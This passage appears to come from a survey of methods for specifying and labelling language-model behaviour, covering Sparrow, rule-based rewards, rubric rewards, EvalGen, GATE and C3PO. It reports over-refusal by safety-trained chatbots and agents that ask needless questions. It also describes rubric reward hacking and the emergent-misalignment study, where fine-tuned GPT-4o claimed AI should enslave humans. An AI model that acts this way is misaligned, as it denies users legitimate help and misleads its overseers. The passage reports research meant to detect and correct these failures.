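Glaese and colleagues found that training could make biases of this kind worse. One of their tests used Winogender, a set of sentences about people in various occupations that researchers use to measure gender stereotypes. Scores range from −1 for a model that always goes against the stereotype to 1 for a model that always reinforces it, and 0 is balanced. Chinchilla scored 0.06 and Sparrow scored 0.10. Both are close to balanced, but Sparrow reinforced stereotypes slightly more than Chinchilla while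 following the rules better.

Reinforcement learning may contribute to this. If people only slightly prefer the stereotyped version of a story, training can turn that small difference in reward into a large difference in how often the model writes it. To detect the problem, a developer would have to sample many replies to similar prompts and measure the whole set, because more labels of the same kind would not reveal it.

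### Replacing the raters with a model

Sparrow's rules were short enough for a person to apply, and later language models could apply such rules too. In a method they call rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues also used separate rules but had a language model check whether responses followed them.

The work started from a written policy on unsafe requests. Under this policy, the chatbot should refuse some requests briefly. It should decline others, such as a request for methods of self-harm, with more care and acknowledge the user's distress. It should comply with requests that only sound dangerous, such as one to classify a hateful text.

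The researchers broke this policy into yes-or-no statements about a reply, which they call propositions, such as "contains a short apology" and "contains judgmental language that criticizes the user's request". A set of rules then classes combinations of propositions as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request. A refusal that lectures the user is less good than a plain one, and a reply that contains the forbidden material is the worst.

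A second language model, the grader, reads the reply and answers yes or no to each proposition. The researchers use the probability it gives to "yes" as a number. They also calculate the probability that the reply is ideal, less good or unacceptable. The total reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{tot}}(p,c)=R_{\mathrm{rm}}(p,c)+\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,\phi_i(p,c),$$

where $p$ is the prompt, $c$ is the reply, $R_{\mathrm{rm}}$ is the score from an ordinary reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness, and the $\phi_i$ are the numbers from the grader. There are between 18 and 23 of them, depending on the type of request.

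Unlike Sparrow's average, this sum has a weight $w_i$ for each number. Fitting the weights requires sets of replies in a known order. Instead of asking people to compare replies, the researchers had a model write one perfect refusal, a couple of refusals with deliberate faults, and one reply containing the forbidden material. The order is known from the instructions for each reply, provided that the model followed them. The researchers then chose weights that made the total reward rank the replies correctly.

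People labelled far less for OpenAI's method than for Sparrow. The researchers marked which propositions were true of 518 replies, and used the marks to improve the grader's instructions by hand. The two label counts are not directly comparable, because Sparrow's participants were searching for failures in a live chatbot, whereas a model wrote the 518 replies to cover cases that the researchers had already thought of. The method also relied on existing human comparisons for helpfulness.

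The grader had to be a capable model. The smallest one tested judged the propositions correctly only 43.8% of the time, worse than a coin toss. The next two sizes scored 68.1% and 74.8%, and the largest scored 93.6%. This may explain why DeepMind's approach in 2022 relied on people while OpenAI's two years later did not. Mu and colleagues also observed that models were more accurate when judging single propositions than when rating a reply against a long policy all at once, so naming the specific failure helps model graders too.

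Mu and colleagues compared chatbots on an F1 score that is high only if a chatbot is both safe and willing to answer harmless requests:

| Training | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 95.8 |
| Human feedback on safety | 91.7 |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.1 |

The chatbot trained on human safety feedback scored below the one trained on helpfulness data alone, because it had overgeneralised from refusing unsafe requests to refusing safe ones. The chatbot trained with rule-based rewards was comparably safe and refused far fewer safe requests. However, it scored only 1.3 points above the one trained on helpfulness data alone, and the experiment covered four areas of unsafe content for which OpenAI could write clear rules.

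### A rubric for every prompt

Sparrow used the same 23 rules for every conversation, whereas a rubric is a list of criteria written for one prompt, such as "names the side effect that needs urgent care" for a question about a medicine. Developers can use rubrics to train models on tasks that have no single correct answer and that general rules of conduct barely cover.

In the simplest version, described in *RubricArmor* (2026), a model marks each criterion as passed or failed, and the reward is the share that passed. Every criterion has equal weight, much as Sparrow's rules do in its average. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum in which some criteria count for more.

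*Autorubric* (2026) tested such a reward on 402 prompts with detailed instructions. Experts had curated an average of 7.44 criteria for each prompt. On the 81 prompts set aside for validation, the average share of criteria met rose from 75.6% to 79.5%, or about one more criterion for every three or four replies. The number of replies that met all their criteria rose from 21 to 30. The replies also became a third shorter, so the model did not raise its score by writing more.

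This gain is modest and probably slightly overstated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep. The training score also began to fall after the third pass through the data.

Adding up criteria discards information. If one reply to the medicine question omits the urgent side effect and another opens with a clumsy sentence, both may fail one criterion out of eight and earn the same reward. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) points out that fixed weights do not fully solve this. A weight records how important someone thought a criterion was, but a criterion that every current reply passes cannot help to rank those replies, however important it is.

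They borrow a method from educational testing, where an examiner infers a student's ability from which questions the student got right as well as how many. Their model treats the pattern of passes and failures as evidence about the overall quality of a reply. It also selects which criteria to check, because longer rubrics require more requests to the judging model. With a small open model, the method scored an average of 1.7 points higher than GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, across four sets of tasks. The method assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality. Sparrow's rules would fit this assumption poorly, because a reply can be both useful and insulting.

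A model in training may also learn to satisfy the rubric without improving its answers, a problem known as reward hacking. The survey describes this as overfitting to a brittle rubric. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies the problem in medical questions, where language models both generated the rubric's dimensions and judged the replies. If no person reads the replies during training, a rising score can hide a decline in their quality.

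### Written specifications

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on Sparrow, told VentureBeat that the long-term goal was to scale to many more rules, and that they would probably have to become "somewhat hierarchical". OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, has this kind of structure. OpenAI published it in 2024 and released an expanded version into the public domain in 2025.

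OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every policy in the Model Spec has a level of authority. A few hard rules apply whatever a user or developer asks, such as the one against helping someone make a bomb. Most policies are defaults that people can change. By default the model should not be abusive, but a user who asks for a comic roast should generally get one. Sparrow's rule against insults had no such exception, so a rater could apply it by reading the reply alone, whereas a rater applying the Model Spec also needs to know what the user and the developer asked for.

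For grey areas, the document lists considerations to weigh against one another. For example, a model acting on a user's behalf should prefer reversible steps but also finish the task efficiently. The document illustrates difficult points with pairs of replies. In one pair, a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved reply begins the plan, while the other first makes the user consider the ethics of the business. Such a pair combines several forms of label: a good reply, a bad reply and the principle that separates them.

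OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a capable model to work all this out from an instruction such as "be helpful and safe". Intelligence does not determine which trade-offs to make when people's values differ, and nobody can debate a rule that exists only inside a model. These are good reasons to write the rules down, but they do not show that a model will follow them, and OpenAI says its models do not fully do so. Training lags behind changes to the document and cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right output in training for the wrong reason.

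### What people still label

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a test OpenAI built to measure how far its models depart from the Model Spec. The test has 596 prompts covering 225 specific clauses, each with a short rubric. One prompt sets up a bot that must always reply with a single haiku, then has the user ask for three, and the model passes only if it replies with one.

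GPT-5 Thinking, an OpenAI model, uses the Model Spec and the rubric to grade each reply five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The reply passes if its median grade is 6 or 7. GPT-4o passed on 72% of the prompts, o3 on 80% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Two later models, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.4 Thinking, passed on 84% and 87%.

The model that did the grading got the best score, which may partly reflect a bias toward its own interpretation of the rules. The older models are also at a disadvantage, because OpenAI changed some of the rules after training them. None of these rates is comparable with Sparrow's 8%, because Guo and Wolfe used simple, everyday prompts and did not try to provoke violations. They also did not weight the prompts by importance or by how often such requests occur, and they advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously.

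The team used models to help write the prompts and rubrics, but at least one researcher reviewed each prompt for realism and relevance, and researchers also checked every rubric. People then labelled hypothetical replies to each prompt as compliant or not, and the team compared these labels with the rubric's verdicts. The labels test whether a written rule and its automated grader give the results that people intended, whereas Sparrow's raters labelled replies so that a reward model could learn the rules from them.

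When the grader and the person disagree, Guo and Wolfe have a researcher recheck the case to determine whether the rubric was wrong, the grader misread it, or the human label was a mistake.

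## GATE and EvalGen: users who learn what they want while they label

Failure labelling depends on a person who can say which outputs are failures, but each of CoAlign's four pilot users reached sentences they could not label. The problem is harder when a user labels an output confidently and later changes their mind. Two systems provide evidence on how often this happens. GATE asks users questions to help them describe a target behaviour, and EvalGen helps them turn their judgements of a model's outputs into automatic checks.

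### A model that interviews the user

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) addresses the difficulty people have in describing what they want. A user who tells a news app that they like tennis may want match reports or advice on their own serve, and may not notice that the request is ambiguous. In generative active task elicitation (GATE), a language model asks the user questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. The transcript then goes into a model's prompt, and the model predicts how the user would judge new cases, with no additional training.

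GATE tested three kinds of model-generated questions: open questions, such as what hobbies the user has and why they enjoy them; yes-or-no questions, such as whether they like articles about health; and edge cases for the user to judge, such as whether a starving person may steal a loaf that would otherwise go to waste. Generating edge cases resembles AdaTest's search, except that the aim is to learn the most about the user rather than to find cases that a target model gets wrong.

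### Five minutes of questions against five minutes of writing

Li and colleagues recruited 388 people and published their planned analysis before running the experiments. Each person spent five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings of text look like valid email addresses. They then judged a fixed set of 16 articles, 28 situations or 54 strings. GPT-4 asked the questions and predicted the judgements.

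For comparison, some participants spent the five minutes writing a description of what they wanted. For the subject of articles, two other groups labelled real news items, which the researchers picked at random for one group and for variety for the other. Each combination of method and subject had 19 to 31 participants.

The score was the probability that GPT-4 assigned to the participant's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when they said no. The main measure was the improvement in this score over asking nothing, added up across the five minutes, so it favored methods that learned quickly.

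Open questions did significantly better than written descriptions on articles and email addresses, and about as well on the bread task. On articles, they also did better than both kinds of labelling. Across all three kinds of question, the 2023 version of the paper reports that GATE beat written descriptions in seven of ten comparisons, or in six of ten when judged by the final score.

The paper shows the sizes of these gains only in charts, and the sizes depended on how the researchers measured them. In the final version of the paper, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) found that the advantage after the full five minutes was not always statistically significant. They concluded that most of what GPT-4 learned came from the early questions.

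Participants also rated how mentally demanding their task was. They generally found GATE as easy as writing a description or easier, especially when they only had to judge an example or answer yes or no.

The result on articles is at most weak evidence against labelling, because neither labelling group was looking for GPT-4's mistakes and the labels went into a prompt rather than into training. The experiment suggests that an interview is a good way to begin, but it does not test whether searching for failures afterwards would improve on it.

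### What people leave out of their own descriptions

The participants who wrote descriptions overestimated how much their descriptions covered. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the coverage at 5.3 for articles and 5.4 for the bread. After seeing the test cases, they lowered these ratings to 3.9 and 4.8.

For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the written descriptions than with no information. This could be chance, but some people had also written rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu".

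Some apparent contradictions come from how the model interprets an answer. When the researchers reran the predictions with GPT-4o, a later model, the results for email addresses were weaker, which they attributed to noisy answers. In their example, a user answered "no" when asked whether an address should contain a full stop after the @ sign, then accepted "user@domain.edu", which GPT-4o had predicted the user would reject. The two answers are consistent if the user meant that the full stop is optional.

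An interview could also change what the user wants. To check, Li and colleagues compared the share of people who said yes to each test case after answering questions with the share after writing a description. The shares were similar, so the questions did not push people strongly in one direction, though individuals could still have moved in opposite directions.

A questioner can also dwell on one subject and neglect the rest. Mixtral, an open model, tended to do this, though it performed about as well as GPT-4 on articles. After one user mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction, Mixtral's questions kept returning to it for more than ten turns. When the user asked to talk about running instead, Mixtral responded with a question about how running might help in a post-apocalyptic scenario.

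Li and colleagues suggested choosing questions by an explicit measure of uncertainty. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) develop this idea in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* using Bayesian experimental design, a statistical method for choosing the observation likely to be most informative. A good question is then one whose answer will rule out many of the remaining candidate solutions.

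### How EvalGen turns grades into checks

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) introduces EvalGen, which helps developers automatically check the outputs of a language model used in a product. GPT-4 reads the developer's prompt and suggests criteria, such as a word limit or a positive tone, which the developer can edit, delete or add to. For each criterion, GPT-4 then writes several candidate checks. Each check is either a short program or an instruction for a grading model, and it passes or fails each output.

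While GPT-4 runs, the developer grades outputs as good or bad. EvalGen alternates between showing outputs that look bad, because they fail checks that most outputs pass, and outputs that look good. For each criterion, it then keeps the candidate check that best matches the grades.

Agreement has two parts. Coverage $C$ is the share of bad outputs that the checks fail, and the false failure rate $F$ is the share of good outputs that they fail. EvalGen combines them into an alignment score,

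$$A=\frac{2\,C\,(1-F)}{C+(1-F)},$$

which is high only if the checks catch most bad outputs and spare most good ones.

Shankar and colleagues compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier system that chooses the criteria without human help. The two tasks were extracting information from doctors' conversations with patients and writing product descriptions. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs. SPADE received every grade, while EvalGen received 16 grades for each task.

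| | EvalGen | SPADE |
|---|---|---|
| Medical: number of checks | 3 | 5 |
| Medical: bad outputs caught | 33% | 33% |
| Medical: good outputs failed | 10% | 10% |
| Products: number of checks | 4 | 9 |
| Products: bad outputs caught | 73% | 49% |
| Products: good outputs failed | 39% | 39% |

EvalGen did as well or better with fewer checks and far fewer grades. Its checks were still a poor substitute for a human reading the outputs, because they missed two thirds of the bad medical outputs and would have failed about 20 of the 51 good product descriptions.

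### Criteria drift

The researchers then watched nine people use EvalGen for up to 40 minutes each. All nine had built products with language models. In the task the researchers provided, a model extracted and described up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets. A few participants changed the prompt, and one switched to sentiment analysis.

Eight of the nine participants were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted. They were less happy with the finished checks. When asked whether the checks agreed with their grades, they gave ratings from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with an average of 3.8. Shankar and colleagues say the main reason was that participants were still unsure of their criteria while they graded.

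The researchers call this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine participants wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted an existing criterion. For example, two participants began by failing any output containing an entity that was not a proper noun. After seeing how often this happened, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

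Hashtags caused similar trouble, and one person said of them, "it's hard to know until you see it". All the participants had a criterion against hashtags, but one wanted the model to leave out Nike entirely if a tweet mentioned only "#Nike", while another wanted it to extract "Nike" without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and matched only the grades of the participant who wanted "Nike".

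Several participants went back and changed earlier grades. But one twice marked an output as bad, despite thinking it was fine, to match earlier grades. This made the labels more consistent, but a less accurate record of what the participant wanted.

### A tenth output that changes the second label

Suppose a shop uses a model to summarise complaints for a public report, and the manager doesn't want the summaries to reveal who complained. EvalGen has two candidate checks for this criterion, one that looks for names and one that looks for anything that identifies the customer.

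The manager grades nine summaries. Six contain a customer's name, and she marks them bad. She marks the other three good, including the second, "The head teacher of Thornley primary school wants a refund". The tenth reads "The mayor's kettle leaked". It contains no name, but everyone in town knows who the mayor is, so she marks it bad. She then remembers the summary about the head teacher and changes its grade to bad.

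| Alignment score | Check for names | Check for identifying details |
|---|---|---|
| After nine grades | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Tenth marked bad, second still good | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Second changed to bad | 0.86 | 1.00 |

The tenth grade alone would not have changed which check EvalGen kept. In the middle row, the check for names misses one of seven bad summaries, but the check for identifying details wrongly fails one of three good ones. EvalGen keeps the better check, the one for identifying details, only after the manager corrects the old grade.

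### Was the early label a mistake?

The manager may always have wanted to protect her customers and failed to notice the problem in the second summary. If so, her early labels were unreliable, and more care would have improved them. Or she may have had no opinion about job titles until she had to form one in the case of the mayor's kettle. Changing the grade was then part of specifying the target behaviour, and more care at the start would not have replaced it.

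Shankar and colleagues lean towards the view that grading creates the criteria. They doubt that more time would end the drift, because participants adapted their criteria to the outputs they saw, and a new model or prompt will produce different outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep raising questions that existing rules do not answer. But nine people working on one main task for less than an hour cannot show that criteria never settle. The manager's rule might need only two or three revisions.

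*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026), an ethnographic study of a chatbot project, describes a similar process in a longer project. Experts compared their own judgements of the chatbot's replies with scores from a model. When the two disagreed, the experts saw what their written criteria had left out, and they clarified the wording, adjusted the scales and added guidance.

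There is also good evidence that people rate the same thing inconsistently. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. One idea was included both times without the raters being told. The reliability of the repeated rating was 0.59, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. An individual's score had to change by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to show with confidence that their opinion had really changed.

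Yet the weight people gave to qualities such as originality and clarity stayed stable. The average score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance. Most of the variation therefore looks like inconsistent scoring by people with steady priorities. Rating a research idea is harder than checking whether a summary includes a name, so a user labelling clear failures may well be more consistent.

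Later judgements are not always better. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) followed evaluators through three rounds of judging a model's answers. The evaluators reduced a detailed list of criteria to a few general impressions, and tended to reward long, dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible. A user who relabels after hours of reading could apply a worse standard than at the start.

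### What to relabel, and how to test

If early labels are just noisy, the user should label some outputs twice, without seeing the first label, and review those where the two labels differ. If the criterion itself has changed, relabeling a random sample is inefficient because most labels will stay the same. The user can instead reread the outputs on which the old and new versions of the criterion disagree, which in the shop example are only the second and tenth summaries.

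The explanation also matters for a held-out test, the labelled examples the developer keeps out of training to measure the result. If the labels are noisy, the test needs repeated items to measure how consistently the user labels them. If the manager reproduces only 90% of her own labels, a model that matches 90% of them may already be as good as the test can measure.

Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a system to the first set of ratings and had it choose new ideas for the second session. The apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for the change in each person's rating of the repeated idea. The correction is noisy because it relies on a single idea per person, but without it they could have mistaken a change in the raters for an improvement in the system.

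When a user's criterion changes, a test labelled under the old one no longer measures what she wants. If the manager had labelled a test set under her names-only rule, it would count the better check as wrong for catching the head teacher. She has to relabel the test as well, but relabelling can raise a model's score without improving its outputs. Participants who relaxed their rule from "all proper nouns" to "most" made the same outputs more acceptable. A developer can limit this risk by scoring the old and new models on the same relabelled test, and by not telling the labeller which model wrote each output.

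### Interfaces for revising a criterion

Many labelling tools give users no way to record that their criterion has changed. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six interfaces for collecting feedback. One, DxHF, splits two replies into claims and links the related ones so a person can compare them point by point. But the person still chooses one reply at the end, and all six interfaces record feedback only as comparisons or rankings, without the reason for the choice.

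*Evalet* (2025) describes a tool that keeps more of this information. It splits each output into fragments and shows how a model rated each one on a criterion. Users can mark a fragment as a positive example, a negative example, or something the criterion should ignore. In the paper's example, a user excludes wordplay from a criterion for creativity. After rerunning the evaluation, the user can look at a map of similar fragments to see whether the model followed the correction.

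*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with EvalGen's, presents Attune, a tool for scoring large sets of texts. In one example, a simulated disaster, GPT-4.1 gave two injured children the same urgency score of 4. Clinicians gave 4 to the child with no pulse and 2 to the one who was breathing and making eye contact. A clinician who sees only the scores cannot tell what the model misjudged.

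Attune first compares records in pairs, scores them from those comparisons, and then derives criteria and rules that account for the scores. Users can move a record to a different score, edit a rule, or explain the problem in plain English, and Attune turns each correction into a constraint on the next round of scoring. This addresses a complaint from the 12 people in an earlier study, who had to correct scores by chatting with a model. One wanted to change a few records and found that the model had re-scored everything.

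Chopra and colleagues report that Attune was more accurate than an ordinary scoring prompt on three sets of tasks. Eight experts in fields including healthcare and law tried it and quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. Their quick trust is a mixed result because those criteria begin as a summary of the model's own comparisons, so a user who has not yet decided what they want could adopt the model's standard without noticing.

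Attune also lets users build a test set by entering the right score for records as they inspect them. After each revision, they can see whether Attune's scores have moved closer to their own. But users will tend to add the cases that look wrong, which biases the accuracy figure. They also see Attune's score before giving theirs, which may influence them.

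## C3PO and intervention labels: how far one correction should reach

Suppose a user wants shorter work emails but longer personal ones. The model writes a rambling draft to a client, and the user tells it to be brief. The model should apply this to the next client email but not to a letter to the user's sister. Correcting the one draft would not show the model which other messages the correction applies to. AdaTest users found such limits by searching for failures again after every repair, but that takes several rounds of labelling, and many people would rather write one sentence.

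Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, tried to correct a model with a single sentence of feedback. In their method, C3PO, language models generate prompts where the feedback applies and prompts where it doesn't. The developer then trains the model to change its replies to the first group and keep its replies to the second.

### From a sentence to a training set

In the experiments, one piece of feedback was that the model should answer specific Python coding questions with only a code snippet. C3PO turns feedback like this into training data as follows.

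1. GPT-4 lists categories of prompts in which the feedback might matter, such as data structures in various languages.
2. For each category, GPT-4 writes prompts to which the feedback applies, such as "Write a basic Queue class in Python". It also writes near misses, such as "What good C++ libraries are there for trees?". C3PO adds unrelated prompts from a public data set, such as a question about the Haitian revolution.
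3. The model that the user wants to correct answers all of these prompts as it normally would. Where the feedback applies, it then revises its answer to follow the feedback. The two versions make a comparison that the revised one always wins.
4. The model trains on these comparisons, and also on its own unrevised answers to the near misses and the unrelated prompts.

The loss has one term for each kind of prompt:

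$$L_{\mathrm{C3PO}}=L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(D_{\mathrm{in}})+\lambda_1L(D_{\mathrm{out}})+\lambda_2L(D_{\mathrm{near}}).$$

$D_{\mathrm{in}}$ contains the comparisons, and $L_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the DPO loss given earlier. $D_{\mathrm{out}}$ contains the unrelated prompts and $D_{\mathrm{near}}$ the near misses, with 960 of each for every piece of feedback. $L$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with the model's original answer as the target output. The first term changes the model's behaviour, and the other two keep its answers to unrelated prompts and near misses close to the originals.

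The holding terms matter because the first term can push harder than it seems to. Nobody judges the comparisons, so all they record is which reply came from the model with the feedback, whose distribution is $\pi^+$, and which came from the model without it, $\pi^-$. Given two replies $y$ and $y'$, one from each source, Bayes' rule gives the probability that $y$ is the revised one:

$$\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)\,\pi^-(y'\mid x)}{\pi^+(y\mid x)\,\pi^-(y'\mid x)+\pi^+(y'\mid x)\,\pi^-(y\mid x)}.$$

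This is the Bradley-Terry model with the reward $r(x,y)=\log\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}$. Putting that reward into the known best solution for DPO, with the original model as the starting point, gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi^-(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y\mid x)}{\pi^-(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If $\beta=1$, the best solution is $\pi^+$, the model with the feedback. A smaller $\beta$ exaggerates the difference between $\pi^+$ and the original model. Suppose the original model writes a short email 20% of the time and $\pi^+$ does so 60% of the time. The best solution writes short emails 60% of the time at $\beta=1$ and 90% of the time at $\beta=0.5$. At $\beta=0.1$, the value Stephan and colleagues used, nearly all its emails would be short. A single pass of fine-tuning may not get that far, but it moves the model in that direction, and the DPO term contains no prompts that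 would limit the shift.

The holding terms also need careful weighting. Stephan and colleagues found that both weights had to be above zero, but that raising $\lambda_2$ beyond 0.1 made the model much worse at following the feedback while barely reducing the feedback's spread to other prompts. They also tried a stricter version that kept the model's whole distribution of next tokens close to the original on unrelated prompts, but this substantially weakened the feedback's effect on prompts where it did apply.

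### How well the model followed the feedback, and where else it did

Stephan and colleagues tested C3PO on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, using 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of the feedback themselves, and the other half came from GPT-4. The adherence score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much better the trained model followed the feedback than the original did on prompts where the feedback applied. The spread score measures how much the model's tendency to follow the feedback changed on prompts where the feedback did not apply, so zero is best. The overall score is the average of adherence and one minus spread.

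| Method | Adherence | Spread | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.587 |
| The same, with reasoning about relevance first | 0.402 | 0.246 | 0.578 |
| Fine-tuning on the revised replies | 0.470 | 0.269 | 0.601 |
| The same, plus prompts to hold fixed | 0.367 | 0.133 | 0.617 |
| DPO on the comparisons alone | 0.326 | 0.517 | 0.405 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 | 0.707 |

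Putting the feedback in the prompt produced the best adherence, but the model also applied the feedback widely where it was irrelevant, even though the prompt said to use it only if relevant. Compared with prompting, C3PO reduced adherence by about a sixth and this misapplication by 70%. A model trained with DPO without the holding terms misapplied the feedback as much as the prompted model did and followed it only half as well.

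The overall score weights adherence and spread equally, but not every user would. Prompting scores higher than C3PO if adherence is given more than about three times the weight of spread. A user might choose that weighting for a rule such as "never mention my medical history at work", where missing one case is much worse than being too discreet elsewhere.

The test probably overstates how well C3PO works. The test prompts were new, but they came from the same categories as the training prompts, so the scores do not measure performance in situations GPT-4 never listed. GPT-4 also decided where each piece of feedback applied and did most of the scoring. If it misunderstood the user's boundary, the mistake could be in both the training data and the test. For example, an email to a colleague who is also a close friend might be work or personal, and C3PO has no step where the user decides which.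 CoAlign's users labelled such cases themselves. A developer could combine the two approaches by showing the user a few of the generated near misses before training.

*Clarify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to image classifiers. A user looks at images the classifier got right and wrong, then completes the sentence "The AI is often wrong on images that have ____ in it". If the classifier should tell squares from ovals but has learned to rely on colour, the user might write "red". The software immediately shows which images match the phrase and how well the phrase separates errors from correct answers, so the user can reword it. The system then reweights the training images and retrains the classifier.

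In a study with 26 non-experts, a few minutes of using Clarify raised accuracy on the worst-performing groups of images by an average of 17.1%. An expert then used it on ImageNet, a large public image collection, and found 31 groups that the classifier handled badly. Retraining raised average worst-case accuracy on these groups from 21.1% to 28.7% and lowered overall accuracy by only 0.2%. The classifier still got most images in these groups wrong, so a good description of a failure is not enough to fix it completely.

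### When narrow training changes behaviour elsewhere

C3PO's spread score covers only one kind of side effect. For example, it measures whether a model told to write shorter work emails also shortens its other replies, but not whether the model has become less honest. Experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects, suggest that unrelated changes like this are worth checking for.

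In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. Because the researchers selected the questions, 20% is not an estimate of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

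Training on the same insecure code did not cause the change when Betley and colleagues altered the requests so that the user said the code was for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned something about what kind of assistant would give such an answer, which depends on the circumstances. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar effect with good behaviour, which generalised further when they added ethical reasons to the example replies.

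Later work reproduced the effect with other data and much smaller models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in a model with half a billion parameters. The damage may be easy to repair once someone notices it. Researchers at OpenAI reported in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that fine-tuning on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour.

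These experiments used thousands of deliberately bad answers, whereas a person labelling failures tries to supply good ones, so the results don't show that an occasional wrong label would have the same effect. They do show that a developer needs to know more than a correction's subject matter to predict how far it will reach. After fine-tuning on corrections about email, it makes sense to run a general safety test as well as check other emails.

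### Which step of an agent's work to correct

When a language model acts as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps, a correction also has to apply to the right step. If a coding agent runs 50 commands and one bad command makes the program fail, a label on the whole attempt does not identify that command, and training on the label could discourage the 49 good ones too. A supervisor who watches the agent and intervenes when it goes wrong leaves a more precise record of where the error occurred.

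In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) used such records to look for the part of a model's computation that produced the mistake. Their small preprint covers one failure in a toy office. The agent sees a one-line request and three items, and must either act on an item or ask a question. If someone asks it to ship the draft addressed to Sam and there is only one such draft, it should act. Four of the five models asked a needless question in well over 80% of such cases.

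A fixed rule assigned the intervention labels, because the software stored which item each request referred to. To check the rule against human judgement, the researchers had an annotator from outside their team label 60 episodes. After they corrected some typing errors, the annotator's agreement with the rule was 0.90, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nobody has yet tried the method on interventions that supervisors made during real work.

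A language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, called activations, which it updates layer by layer. Zavattari and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict from these numbers, just before the reply, whether the agent would ask or act. The classifier's weights give a direction $d$ of length one. They then moved the activations $h$ along that direction only, to a chosen position $c$:

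$$h'=h+(c-d^{\top}h)\,d.$$

If the direction affects the decision, moving far enough along it towards "act" should make the agent act. In episodes kept out of training, setting $c$ well past the average position for episodes in which the agent acted turned between 72% and 100% of needless questions into actions. Setting $c$ to the average itself worked in only 12% to 20% of cases in four models and 75% in the fifth.

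Random directions almost never changed the decision, succeeding at most once in 74 attempts. But the researchers tried them only at the milder setting, so they should be compared with the learned direction's lower figures, from that same setting. On one model, gemma, a direction that separated "always ask" from "never ask" instructions did better than the learned one, changing all 76 decisions at the milder setting. The learned direction therefore affects the decision, but it is not necessarily the only direction that does, or the most effective.

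The result also covers only five of thirteen model families. The method needs examples of the same model both asking and acting on clear requests, and most of the other families nearly always asked or never did.

Interventions alone would not have revealed why the agents asked. In four of the five families, a second classifier could tell from the activations that the request was clear even when the agent went on to ask. The researchers altered this signal in two models, which changed almost none of the decisions. A developer who assumed that the agents mistook clear requests for ambiguous ones, and trained them to recognise ambiguity, might therefore be fixing the wrong problem in those four families. The needless questions went with real uncertainty only in Phi-4, which asked needlessly about a third of the time. The same label can thus call for different repairs in different models.

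### Ask less, or ask only when necessary

Zavattari and colleagues next tried to make the correction permanent. They fine-tuned each model on the rule's corrections and the model's own good replies. One version changed only the layers near where the direction had worked, and the other changed all the layers. A model passed only if it needed far fewer interventions, kept its general abilities, and asked at most ten fewer useful questions per hundred ambiguous requests.

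| Model | Needless questions changed: strong setting | Mild setting | Runs passed: selected layers | Runs passed: all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 97% | 20% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| gemma-2-2b | 83% | 12% | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 72% | 20% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 95% | 16% | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Phi-4 | 100% | 75% | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

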